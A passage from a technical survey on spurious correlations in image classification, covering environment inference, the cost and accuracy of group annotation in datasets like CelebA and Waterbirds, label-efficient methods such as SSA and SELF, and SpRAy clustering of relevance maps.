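| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Each method that does not use environment labels fails badly on one of the two datasets. EIIL does slightly better than IRM on CMNIST, but only because its built-in bias happens to suit that benchmark.

### When extra information is enough

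Lin and colleagues then suppose that every example comes with an additional variable $Z$, such as the time or place of recording. Their method learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides the examples into environments, choosing the division that makes the classifier's current features look as unstable as possible. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the lowest expected loss with which $X$ can predict $Y$, which for the usual log loss is the conditional entropy. The method identifies the invariant features under two conditions:

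- For every division $\rho$, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Knowing the environment adds nothing to the invariant features.
- For every spurious feature $X_s^k$ there is a division $\rho$ with $H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for some $C > 0$. Each spurious feature is unstable under at least one division.

In the two-feature example, let $Z$ be the source. In the first history, knowing the source leaves $H(Y \mid A)$ at 0.469 bits but lowers $H(Y \mid B)$ from 0.722 to 0.711, so both conditions hold and B is the spurious feature. In the second history, knowing the source leaves $H(Y \mid B)$ unchanged but lowers $H(Y \mid A)$ from 0.469 to 0.448, so A is the spurious feature. Recording the source takes one bit per example and is enough to identify the spurious feature, although that bit describes neither feature.

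The proof also assumes that the model is flexible enough, that every feature contains information about the class that the others lack, and that adding features does not cancel the penalty for a spurious one. It covers selection from features the algorithm can observe directly and extends to linear mixtures of them, but Lin and colleagues have no such guarantee for the nonlinear features of a deep network. Under similar assumptions, they show that the two conditions are also necessary for their method. The method drops an invariant feature if the first condition fails and keeps a spurious one if the second fails.

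One also cannot construct $Z$ from the training set. Dividing the examples by class, for instance, makes every feature look unstable, because the part an example falls in then determines its class. The same problem arises if the division can depend freely on input and class together, or on each example's index.

Finding a suitable $Z$ takes some knowledge of the domain. In a task that classified land cover from satellite data and tested on Africa, using location as $Z$ gave 66.1% accuracy, while using climate variables gave 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to climate being informative about land cover itself, which violates the first condition. In a version of CelebA where the class is smiling and the spurious attribute is gender, using seven other annotations of each face as $Z$ gave a worst test accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 47.6% for ERM and 75.0% for IRM with gender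 labels. However, a project that can't get labels for the spurious attribute is unlikely to have seven other annotations for each image.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, object that nobody can verify these conditions on $Z$ without making more assumptions. They study graphs, such as molecules, and replace $Z$ with two assumptions. The first is that each spurious feature's relation to the class differs between at least two training environments. The second is that the intended and spurious features differ consistently in how strongly they predict the class. They prove that learning is impossible if either assumption fails, and claim that the second resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample.

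That claim looks too strong. In both histories above, A predicts the class better than B at both sources, so both satisfy the two assumptions, yet the pooled data are identical. Knowing that one feature is always stronger is not enough without knowing which one. Chen and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the size of the intended part of the graph is known, which is further extra information. Their method, GALA, works well in their experiments. Its accuracy is 84.3% where the intended feature is stronger, compared with 77.3% for ERM, and 72.5% in the hardest case where the spurious feature is stronger, compared with 42.7% for ERM. However, none of their four synthetic datasets is a copy of another with the two features swapped, so they did not repeat the test that EIIL failed.

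### Cases that seem to escape the argument

On Waterbirds, the bird fully determines the class, while the background matches the class in only 95% of the training images. An algorithm could adopt the rule that a perfect predictor is the intended one. The choice of groups would also hardly matter with unlimited data and a network that recognized birds without error, because a classifier that used only the bird would make no errors in any group, however the groups were drawn.

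Real training falls short of this. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to convergence and showed that a network can fit the training images without relying on the bird. Its bird features are also imperfect, as Kirichenko and colleagues' classifier still made some errors on plain gray backgrounds. A perfect intended feature is even a problem for Lin and colleagues' method, since adding the background then brings no penalty however the data are divided. They expect such features to be rare because most real classes involve some noise.

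The rule also requires some training examples in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label. If every waterbird in the training set stood on water and every landbird on land, both features would predict the label perfectly and the minority groups would be empty. True group labels wouldn't help Group DRO then, because there would be no minority examples to give weight to.

A spurious feature may do no harm if it is harder to learn than the intended one. *Learning from Failure* (2020) calls a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and benign if it doesn't. In its experiments, swapping the target and the bias attribute turned a malignant bias into a benign one. The paper attributes this to the network's tendency to learn the easier feature, such as color rather than digit shape. When the bias is benign, ERM already does what the user wants, and the risk is correcting the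 model unnecessarily.

Creager and colleagues showed this risk by varying the share of wrong class labels in CMNIST, which changes how well shape predicts the class. When more than 20% of the labels were wrong, color was the better predictor, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. When fewer than 10% were wrong, shape was the better predictor, ERM did well, and EIIL failed because it treated shape as the feature to avoid. EIIL did well at every noise level when they gave it a hand-coded classifier that used only color, which in effect specified the spurious feature in advance.

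When there are several spurious features, correctly identifying one of them does not solve the two-feature problem. Let A and B both be spurious, and add an intended feature C that agrees with the class in 70% of the examples, independently of the others. With groups based on A, a classifier that follows B has a WGA of 80%, compared with 70% for one that follows C. The classifier that follows C has the highest WGA only when the groups are based on both A and B. This requires eight groups instead of four, and the two smallest have only 10 examples each. Each additional binary attribute doubles the number of groups.

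Environment labels have a similar limit. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyzed a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which each environment shifts the spurious features in proportion to the class. If the shifts are the same in every environment, no number of examples is enough to identify the intended features. Their general condition for exposing every spurious direction requires at least one more environment than there are directions, so ten directions require eleven environments. Fewer can suffice if the variation has a simpler structure. In one regime, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the environments differ, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples the number needed.

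### The extra information available in practice

Extra information can come from an assumption about what networks learn first, from a second dataset or from a person's judgment.

Methods that infer groups from a model's errors assume that networks learn the spurious feature first. Garg and colleagues state this as a formal assumption: the first model's prediction matches the spurious attribute with probability $1 - \epsilon$. If the attribute matches the class in a share $\rho$ of the examples, the minority groups' share of the errors is

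$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, minority examples make up 72% of the first model's errors. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, they make up 17%, so inferring groups from errors needs a first model that almost always follows the spurious attribute. If the model follows the intended feature, its errors identify the wrong groups. In the two-feature example with B spurious, a classifier that follows A makes 100 errors, and 20% of them are B's minority examples, the same share as in the whole training set.

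A second dataset helps if the spurious correlation is stronger or weaker in it than in the training data. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, infer groups from such a comparison and say that obtaining the comparison data requires no assumptions. But their method assumes that the correlation that changes is the spurious one. If a second hospital diagnosed patients more carefully, the intended feature's correlation with the class would change too. They also suggest drawing the comparison data from the training set itself by non-uniform resampling. In the two-feature example, whoever designs the resampling then decides whether the method treats A or B as spurious, because discarding some of the examples in which a feature disagrees with the class changes that feature's correlation with the class.

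A person who knows the subject can often say at once that the bird matters and the background doesn't. They may be judging the images, a cluster of explanation maps or the choice of $Z$. Their judgment covers only the features they have noticed. Delzer and Bender also warn that clusters of explanation maps can reflect confounders that arose by chance. After the spurious feature has been named, someone still has to label the training examples.

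## Manual annotation and its cost

To label groups by hand, people have to name the spurious attribute, define its values and assign a value to each example. Researchers who use benchmarks rarely see this work because whoever built the dataset has already done it.

### Naming the attribute and defining its values

*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025), a paper on image recognition, describes a quick way to find spurious attributes. For each category, the researchers generated heatmaps for five random training images. They also consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT. They then asked whether each attribute belonged to the main object rather than to a separate background element, answered yes, no or unsure, and labeled the attribute spurious if the answer was no. They made all the judgments themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers.

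Five images are enough to notice a background that accompanies 95% of a class, but a watermark on 10% of the images would be missing from all five with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. Asking whether a feature is a property of the pictured subject also works better for backgrounds than for other attributes. Gender in CelebA is a property of the person, so it would pass as a legitimate feature.

Some attributes have obvious values, such as whether an image has a watermark. Delzer and Bender point out that background color and object size have no natural dividing line, and in such cases they assign the two labels arbitrarily. Any threshold puts some nearly identical images in different groups, and annotators will make most of their errors close to it. Suppose background brightness varies evenly between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and annotators misjudge brightness by anything up to 0.05 in either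 direction. They then mislabel 2.5% of the images, which is a lot if the minority groups make up 5%. A threshold can also hide a failure, because a classifier that gets only the darkest tenth of the "dark" group wrong still has 90% accuracy on that group.

Attributes with several values raise a different problem. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments to be classified as toxic or non-toxic, the spurious attribute is the social group that a comment mentions, such as Muslims or women. A comment can mention several, so the groups overlap. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, therefore trained with only two values, any identity or none, but evaluated each identity separately. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, used the two values for evaluation as well. They list a worst-group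 accuracy of 80.4% for Group DRO, compared with 69.1% in Nam and colleagues' experiments. Much of the gap probably comes from how finely each paper divided the comments for evaluation, though the training runs also differed.

### What rarity costs

To find $m$ examples of a group, a project has to label about $m/p$ images, where $p$ is the group's share of the images it looks through. Blond men are 0.85% of CelebA's training images, so finding 100 of them requires labeling about 11,700 random images. But the class labels already show who is blond, so annotators need to search only the 24,267 blond images. Men make up 5.7% of these, which cuts the number to about 1,750, with a standard deviation of about 170. In a small dataset, the rare examples may run out. Labeling the background of all 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set would turn up only 56 on land.

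Finding images from the rarest group takes much longer when a dataset has several spurious attributes, because each one multiplies the number of groups by its number of values. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) gives the example of UrbanCars, where both the background and an object next to the car can be misleading. Each attribute adds only one question per image but makes the rarest group much smaller. If each of two attributes breaks the usual pattern in 5% of a class, independently of the other, both break it in 0.25%. Finding 100 such images means checking about 40,000 images from that class, which takes about 80,000 answers.

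To estimate hours and money, the table assumes that an untrained annotator takes five seconds per image and costs $15 an hour, and that a specialist takes one minute per image and costs $150 an hour. These are round, illustrative numbers, not market prices. The specialist columns assume a dataset that is as large as CelebA and has an equally rare group, but that only specialists can label.

| Labeling task | Labels | Untrained annotator | Specialist |
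|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blond men, searching blond images only | 1,750 | 2.4 hours, $36 | 29 hours, $4,400 |
| 100 blond men, searching at random | 11,700 | 16 hours, $240 | 196 hours, $29,000 |
| All training and validation images | 182,637 | 254 hours, $3,800 | 3,044 hours, $457,000 |

Garg and colleagues call Group DRO's annotations expensive, as do many papers on the subject. This seems exaggerated for CelebA, where a full set of gender labels would cost less than a month of an engineer's salary even at three times the assumed rate. Nam and colleagues presume that group labels cost more than class labels because the annotator has to understand both the class and the spurious attribute. That doesn't hold when the class labels already exist. Most people can tell water from forest but need some knowledge of birds to tell a waterbird from a landbird. In MultiNLI, a program can find the negation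 words without an annotator.

The cost argument is much stronger in medicine. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of lung cancer detection, where the "cancer" class may contain solid and subsolid tumors, or central and peripheral ones. Telling these apart takes a specialist. In pathology, the cost depends on the attribute. Delzer and Bender mention networks that detected cancer from staining patterns specific to a laboratory or scanner. Group labels for the laboratory cost almost nothing if the hospital's records name it for every slide; otherwise, someone with experience of stains has to judge each slide.

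Some group labels can't be obtained at any price. Lokhande and colleagues note that people may choose not to reveal their gender or race, and LaBonte and colleagues list privacy and fairness, along with financial cost, as reasons groups are hard to annotate.

### How good human labels are

A professional labeling company produced CelebA's labels, and the dataset's creators published neither the company's instructions nor an estimate of its errors. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) checked the labels in three ways in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*.

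In the first check, two annotators independently labeled 1,000 random CelebA images for all 40 attributes. They disagreed on gender in 23 images, on blond hair in 101 and on smiling in 141. They disagreed on high cheekbones in 512, which is no better than chance. Only 12 attributes reached 95% agreement. Gender had some of the highest agreement, but its 2.3% disagreement rate is more than twice the share of blond men in the dataset.

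Many disagreements came from loose definitions. The two annotators differed on eyeglasses in only three images, all showing people with glasses pushed up on their heads. Most disagreements about hats involved scarves, visors and similar items. A written definition that covers such cases would prevent some of these disagreements, but not those about attributes like high cheekbones, where the boundary is vague.

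Wu and colleagues found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and compared the dataset's labels for each pair. The gender label differed in 12 pairs, blond hair in 112 and smiling in 196. Matching labels can still be wrong, since an annotator can make the same mistake twice.

The third check measured accuracy directly. Two people labeled at least 500 images for each original value of the 12 reliable attributes and settled their disagreements by discussion. CelebA's label was wrong for 0.2% of the images it marks as not male, 4.2% of those it marks as male, and 43% of those it marks as bald. *MAAD-Face* (2020), a paper that introduces another face dataset, estimates that CelebA's annotations are 85% accurate across all 40 attributes, but warns against reading such figures as absolute values.

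A low error rate in a large group can put many wrong examples in a small group, and a check of the overall error rate won't reveal it. CelebA's training set has 68,261 images labeled male. At an error rate of 4.2%, about 2,900 of them would show women. If these women are blond as often as the other women in the dataset (24%), about 690 of them are blond, which is half of the 1,387 "blond men". The true number may be far lower, because the 4.2% is based on 21 errors in 500 images, the checkers saw only cropped faces, and the errors may be rarer among blond people. Anyone who pays for group labels should still have a second person check every example in the smallest groups, which in CelebA means 1,387 extra labels.

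Wu and colleagues also cleaned one attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, without relabeling every image. They began with a hand-labeled subset and trained several classifiers on random parts of it. Where the classifiers agreed on the remaining images and a manual audit found few errors, they accepted the labels. They labeled small sets of disputed images by hand and carried large sets into the next round, until the estimated error rate was below 5%. This took 60,858 manual labels, 30% of the dataset. They also dropped 166 unusable images and gave 797 others a third value, "information not visible", for example when a microphone covers the mouth. Group DRO requires every example to belong to a group, so it is not obvious how to assign these images.

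### Labeling a few examples and predicting the rest

Since a classifier can learn to recognize the spurious attribute, a project can label some examples by hand and let a network label the others. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), the method of Nam and colleagues, does this in four steps:

1. Take a small set with group labels, and divide the unlabeled training set into parts.
2. Train a network to predict the spurious attribute. On the labeled examples it learns from the true values. On all but one part of the unlabeled examples it learns from its own predictions, provided that its confidence exceeds a threshold.
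3. Use the network to label the remaining part, and repeat with a different part left out until every training example has a predicted label.
4. Run Group DRO on the predicted groups, and use the true labels for model selection.

A single confidence threshold would favor the large groups, on which the network becomes confident sooner. SSA therefore fixes the threshold only for the smallest group, $g_{\min}$, and sets the threshold $\tau_g$ of every other group as low as it can while keeping

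$$|D_L(g)| + |D_U(g, \tau_g)| \;\le\; |D_L(g_{\min})| + |D_U(g_{\min}, \tau_{g_{\min}})|.$$

Here $D_L(g)$ contains the labeled examples of group $g$, and $D_U(g, \tau)$ contains the unlabeled ones that the network assigns to $g$ with confidence at least $\tau$. In one CelebA run, a single threshold admitted 45,897 women who aren't blond and 712 blond men. With separate thresholds, each group contributed between 501 and 716 images.

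The table shows WGA in percent when SSA uses all or part of the validation set as its labeled examples. The last row shows Group DRO with every label for comparison.

| Labeled examples | Waterbirds labels | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA labels | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, whole validation set | 1,199 | 89.0 | 19,867 | 89.8 |
| SSA, 20% | 240 | 88.9 | 3,973 | 88.9 |
| SSA, 10% | 120 | 88.9 | 1,987 | 90.0 |
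| SSA, 5% | 60 | 87.1 | 993 | 86.7 |
| Group DRO | 5,994 | 89.2 | 182,637 | 88.5 |

The CelebA result with 993 labels is impressive because only about nine of the labeled images show blond men. On Waterbirds, SSA benefits from the balanced validation set, as JTT did. Sixty images from that set include six or seven waterbirds on land, while 60 images in the training proportions would usually include one or none. On MultiNLI, SSA reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.5% with 4,123 labels, compared with 76.6% for Group DRO with all 288,637.

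These results don't require accurate group labels. With 993 labels, SSA's network correctly identified the gender of 75.7% of blond men and 92.7% of blond women. At those rates, the group predicted to be blond men in the training set would contain about 1,050 men and 1,670 women.

*BARACK* (Sohoni, Sanjabi et al., 2022) uses the same two stages with a simpler predictor that learns only from the labeled examples. Its main refinement is giving the predictor each example's known class, so the predictor never has to tell blond men from dark-haired men. Without the class information, the final WGA often fell by 10 points or more. With 32 labeled examples per group for training and another 32 for validation, BARACK's WGA was 89.6% on Waterbirds and 83.8% on CelebA, while Group DRO with all labels reached 90.9% and 89.3%.

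Four groups with 64 examples each make 256 labels, but finding those examples requires labeling many more images. Sohoni and colleagues drew the examples from each group separately, which is possible only if the labels already exist. Finding 64 blond men takes about 1,100 labels on blond images, and the non-blond groups add about 130. BARACK therefore needs about 1,230 labels on CelebA, slightly more than the 993 random labels with which SSA did three points better.

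### Using partial labels without guessing the rest

Lokhande and colleagues object to predicted labels on ethical grounds. If people have chosen to conceal their race or gender, a model that guesses it violates their privacy, and someone could misuse the guesses. Their method, Worst-off DRO, considers a whole set $\mathcal{C}$ of possible group assignments instead and trains against the worst of them:

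$$\min_\theta \; \max_q \; \max_{\hat g \in \mathcal{C}} \; \sum_g q_g \, \frac{\sum_i \hat g_{ig}\, \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))}{\sum_i \hat g_{ig}}.$$

The number $\hat g_{ig}$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which example $i$ belongs to group $g$. An assignment is in $\mathcal{C}$ if it agrees with every known label and gives each group roughly its share of the labeled examples. In practice, the maximizing assignment puts high-loss examples into small groups that already have a high weight.

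If $\mathcal{C}$ contains the true assignment, this objective is an upper bound on the Group DRO objective with true labels. The guarantee that Lokhande and colleagues prove is weak for rare groups. With $K$ labeled examples, it has a failure probability of $2e^{-2K\delta^2}$, where $\delta$ is the error they allow in a group's estimated share. With 8,030 labels, getting this probability below 1% requires a $\delta$ of about 1.8 percentage points, twice the share of blond men.

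The gains were small. With 8,030 labels on CelebA, 62 of them for blond men, accuracy on the minority group was 49%, compared with 45% for ERM and 80% for Group DRO with all labels. With 508 labels on Waterbirds, it was 65%, compared with 60% for ERM and 83% for Group DRO with all labels. Running Group DRO on only the labeled examples was worse than ERM on both datasets, at 40% on CelebA and 44% on Waterbirds. SSA got a far better result on CelebA with an eighth as many labels, although the two papers trained and selected their models differently. On this evidence, not guessing the missing labels gives up most of the benefit of having some labels.

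LaBonte and colleagues economize on labels in another way, by changing the question that annotators answer. Their method, selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), adjusts only the last layer, like DFR, but chooses the examples for it without group labels:

1. Train a network by ERM and keep an early copy of it, from before training finished.
2. Run both versions on held-out examples that have no labels of any kind.
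3. Select the examples on which the two versions disagree most, and ask annotators for their class.
4. Finetune the last layer on these examples.

Minority examples are over-represented among the disagreements, so the selected set is more balanced than the data it comes from. With as few as 20 class labels, WGA reached 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, compared with 92.4% and 87.0% for LaBonte and colleagues' own version of DFR. On Waterbirds, annotators only have to label whether a bird is a waterbird, and nobody has to define background categories for training.

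SELF still uses group labels for model selection, which it performed on half of the validation set. LaBonte and colleagues report that SELF is robust even with 1% of those labels. On CelebA, that would be about 100 images, including one blond man. This is far too few to measure WGA, so the method probably isn't very sensitive to its settings.

Plain retraining of the last layer on a class-balanced set, with no group labels, reached 92.6% on Waterbirds but 73.7% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is again due in large part to the balanced validation set.

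### Describing the attribute instead of labeling examples

Concept DRO replaces labeled training examples with a few pictures of the spurious attribute itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, made the pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. For Waterbirds they generated 50 pictures of land, using the prompts "A photo of bamboo trees" and "A photo of broadleaf trees", and 50 of oceans and lakes. The procedure is as follows:

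1. Train a network by ERM and compute its features $f(x)$ for all the generated pictures.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the land pictures from the water pictures. Its weights form a vector $v$ that points from water to land in the space of features.
3. For every training and validation image, compute the cosine similarity between $f(x)$ and $v$.
4. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to these similarities, and label the images in the distribution with the higher mean as land and the others as water.
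5. Run Group DRO with the resulting groups, and use the inferred groups for model selection too.

The method depends on whether the ERM network has learned the spurious attribute, which is likely if the network relies on it. The inferred groups had an average precision of 76% and recall of 84% on Waterbirds, and about 78% for both on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, close to the 89.9% and 88.9% that Yang, Liu and colleagues list for Group DRO. Forty pictures worked nearly as well as 100.

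The prompts matter more than the number of images. Yang, Liu and colleagues varied how much knowledge of the dataset each prompt reflected, and the table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy (WGA).

| Concept pictures | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the dataset's own distribution | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| Generated, specific prompts | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| Generated, less specific prompts | 80.1 | 87.2 |
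| Generated, general prompts | 53.1 | 75.6 |

With general prompts such as "a photo of a land background", WGA on Waterbirds was 9.5 points below that of ERM. Yang, Liu and colleagues describe the method as robust to the quality of the pictures, which is true of CelebA's middle rows but seems inconsistent with this result. They knew that the land backgrounds in Waterbirds are bamboo and broadleaf forest. A user can learn this by looking through the images, but one who doesn't may get a worse classifier than ERM would give. Validation on the inferred groups may not reveal the problem, because the score would be computed from the same wrong groups. Hand-labeling a few dozen images from each inferred group would be a cheap safeguard.

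The next table compares the methods. Each result comes from the method's own paper, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. For Worst-off DRO, the figure is accuracy on the minority group.

| Method | What people supply for training and model selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 60 group labels on Waterbirds, 993 on CelebA | 87.1 | 86.7 |
| BARACK | 256 group labels, plus the search for rare examples | 89.6 | 83.8 |
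| Worst-off DRO | 508 and 8,030 group labels, plus validation labels | 65 | 49 |
| SELF | as few as 20 class labels, plus group labels for half the validation set | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| Concept DRO | prompts for 100 generated pictures | 88.8 | 88.0 |

### Labeling by vision-language models

A vision-language model can label the attribute from a description alone, with no pictures to generate. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to give matching pairs similar representations. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* describes the usual way of classifying with such a model, which is to write a text for each class and choose the one most similar to the image. The same rule works for a spurious attribute. With a text $t_a$ for each value $a$, such as "a photo of a man", the label is

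$$\hat a(x) = \arg\max_a \; \cos\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_a)\big),$$

where $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ are the model's representations of images and texts. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) infers attribute labels from text descriptions in this manner and combines them with the class labels to form groups. It then uses the groups to reweight the loss while tuning CLIP's prompt for the actual task. A person still has to name the attribute and list its values.

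The accuracy that such a labeler needs depends on how rare the minority group is. Let $\pi$ be the minority's share of its class and $e$ the labeler's error rate, the same for both attribute values. The share of correct examples in the inferred minority group is then

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\pi}{(1-e)\,\pi + e\,(1-\pi)}.$$

For blond men, $\pi$ is 5.7%. The resulting group is 35% men at an error rate of 10%, 54% at 5%, and 86% at 1%. For the group to be 90% men, the error rate has to be below 0.7%, which is lower than the rate at which Wu and colleagues' two human annotators disagreed.

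Combining the model with a human check is more realistic. At a 5% error rate, the model would flag about 2,460 of the 24,267 blond training images as men, and about 1,320 of those would actually show men. A person who checked only the flagged images would need about 190 labels to find 100 blond men, compared with 1,750 without the model.

This saving depends on the model recognizing blond men about as well as other men, but a vision-language model may have learned the same correlation between hair and gender from its own training data. If it mistakes 40% of blond men for women, the person checking the flagged images will never see those men. To check for this error, someone has to label a random sample of the blond images the model did not flag. Even if the model missed 40% of the blond men, only about 3% of the unflagged blond images would show men, so a sample of 300 would contain about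 eight.

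## SpRAy: clustering explanation maps to obtain group labels

Someone must name the spurious attribute before images can be labeled for it, whether by hand or with a vision-language model. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) starts from the trained model instead. It clusters the images' attribution maps, which score how much each part of an image contributed to the prediction. If a classifier recognizes some horses by their shape and others by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo, the maps should form two clusters. A person then looks at some images from each cluster, decides what the model was relying on, and labels the whole cluster at once.

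SpRAy clusters attributions rather than activations, whether the maps come from the input pixels or from an inner layer of the network. An activation measures how strongly a unit responds to an image, and an attribution measures how much that response contributed to the output. Attributions therefore leave out features that the network detects but doesn't use. For example, a unit that responds strongly to gender but has an outgoing weight of zero has a high activation and an attribution of zero.

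### Attribution maps

Most work with SpRAy computes the maps by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP treats the network's output for a class as a quantity of relevance and passes it back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Let $z_{ij}$ be the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, which is the activation of $i$ times the weight between them. Unit $i$ then receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

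If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 6 and 2, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output. Scores can be negative. For example, if a classifier associates a bold watermark with smiling, a bold watermark on an unsmiling face gets negative scores for the "not smiling" class.

The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5, the same relevance of 10 splits into 60 and −50. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use a variant in the network's middle layers that favors positive contributions:

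$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\, R_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight, and $w_{ij}^+$ is $w_{ij}$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. With $\gamma = 1$, the two inputs receive about 17 and −7 instead of 60 and −50. Anders and colleagues use other variants near the input and the output, so anyone who runs SpRAy must choose a combination of rules before clustering.

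Concept relevance propagation (CRP) extends LRP by sending relevance only through selected channels of a layer. If one channel responds to mouths and another to watermarks, CRP can produce a separate map for each.

Attributions from inner layers help when two features occupy the same pixels. For example, a heatmap over a tissue image can't show whether the model used a region's texture or its color. Texture and color may activate different channels of an inner layer, and then their attributions differ. However, a person can't interpret an inner-layer map by looking at it, so they have to judge the cluster from its images.

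### The procedure

The steps below are usually run on one class at a time:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the maps, which speeds up the clustering and makes it less sensitive to small shifts in position.
3. Build a graph that connects each map to its nearest neighbors. The similarity of two connected maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $s_{ij} = \exp\!\big(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)$, where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Unconnected maps have a similarity of zero.
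4. Put the similarities in a matrix $S$ and compute the graph Laplacian $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of $S$.
5. Find the eigenvectors of $L$ that belong to its $q$ smallest eigenvalues and write them side by side as columns. Each row now describes one map with $q$ numbers instead of thousands. This table of numbers is the *spectral embedding*.
6. Cluster the rows with a standard algorithm such as k-means, or plot them in two dimensions and draw the clusters by hand.
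7. Look at the images in each cluster and decide which feature the model used and whether it is spurious. Every image in the cluster gets the corresponding attribute value, which together with its class gives the group label.

The distance in step 3 compares two maps position by position. A watermark that is always in the same corner therefore produces similar maps, while birds in different parts of the picture produce different ones even if the model treats them alike. Shrinking the maps or averaging each channel of an inner layer over all positions reduces this problem.

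The number of neighbors matters for small groups. In a group of ten, each map has only nine others from its group, so if the graph connects every map to its 20 nearest neighbors, at least 11 of those must belong to other groups. These links connect the small group to the rest of the graph, even if the similarity between the linked maps is low.

### Six maps worked through

Take six maps from one class. In the first four the relevance is on a watermark, and in the last two it is on the object. Let maps of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and maps of different kinds a similarity of 0. Each map's similarity to itself is 1, so

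$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The row sums are 4 for the first four maps and 2 for the last two. Dividing each row by its sum changes the ones to 1/4 in the large block and 1/2 in the small block. Subtracting the result from the identity matrix gives $L$, whose eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

Zero appears as an eigenvalue once for each separate block, so the two zeros mean two clusters. Their eigenvectors can be written as $(1,1,1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,0,1,1)$. In the matrix with these as columns, the first four maps have the row $(1,0)$ and the last two have $(0,1)$, so any clustering algorithm will separate them.

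Real maps of different kinds are still somewhat similar. If their similarity is 0.1 instead of 0, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.21, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Only one is exactly zero, but the largest jump, called the *eigengap*, is still between the second and the third, which again suggests two clusters. The second eigenvector is $(1,1,1,1,-3.5,-3.5)$, so the signs of its entries separate the two kinds of map.

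The method works less well when the members of a small group don't resemble each other. If the similarity between the last two maps is lowered from 1 to 0.1, they are as unlike each other as they are unlike the first four, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.31, 0.40, 1, 1 and 1. The largest jump comes after the third, which suggests one cluster of four and two clusters of one. A person looking at the plot would see a group and two stray points, with no sign that the stray points belong together.

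### From finding shortcuts to ranking classes

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced SpRAy in 2019 to find out what strategies a model had learned. The copyright tag on the horse photographs was one of their examples. According to Anders and colleagues, users of the original procedure chose the number of clusters by looking at the eigenvalues themselves, and compared the eigenvalues of different classes to decide which class to inspect. Applications up to 2020 mostly covered datasets with hundreds of images.

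Anders and colleagues adapted SpRAy to datasets with hundreds of classes and millions of images, such as ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They made two changes. The original procedure plotted the similarity matrix, while theirs plots the spectral embedding, so the groups in the picture correspond closely to the clusters that an algorithm finds in the same numbers. They also replaced the manual comparison of classes with a score. For a given clustering of a class, Fisher discriminant analysis compares the scatter between clusters with the scatter within them:

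$$S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{i \in c_k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top.$$

Here $x_i$ is a row of the spectral embedding, $\mu_k$ is the mean of cluster $c_k$, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. A clustering scores highly if its clusters are tight and far apart. Each class's score $\tau$ is the average over several clusterings of that class, and a person inspects the classes with the highest $\tau$ first.

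A high score shows that the model treats some images of a class very differently from the others, but not that either treatment is wrong. Anders and colleagues say that judging this often depends on expert knowledge. A low score is even weaker evidence, because a class in which every image has the watermark may form a single cluster and score low even though the model relies completely on the watermark.

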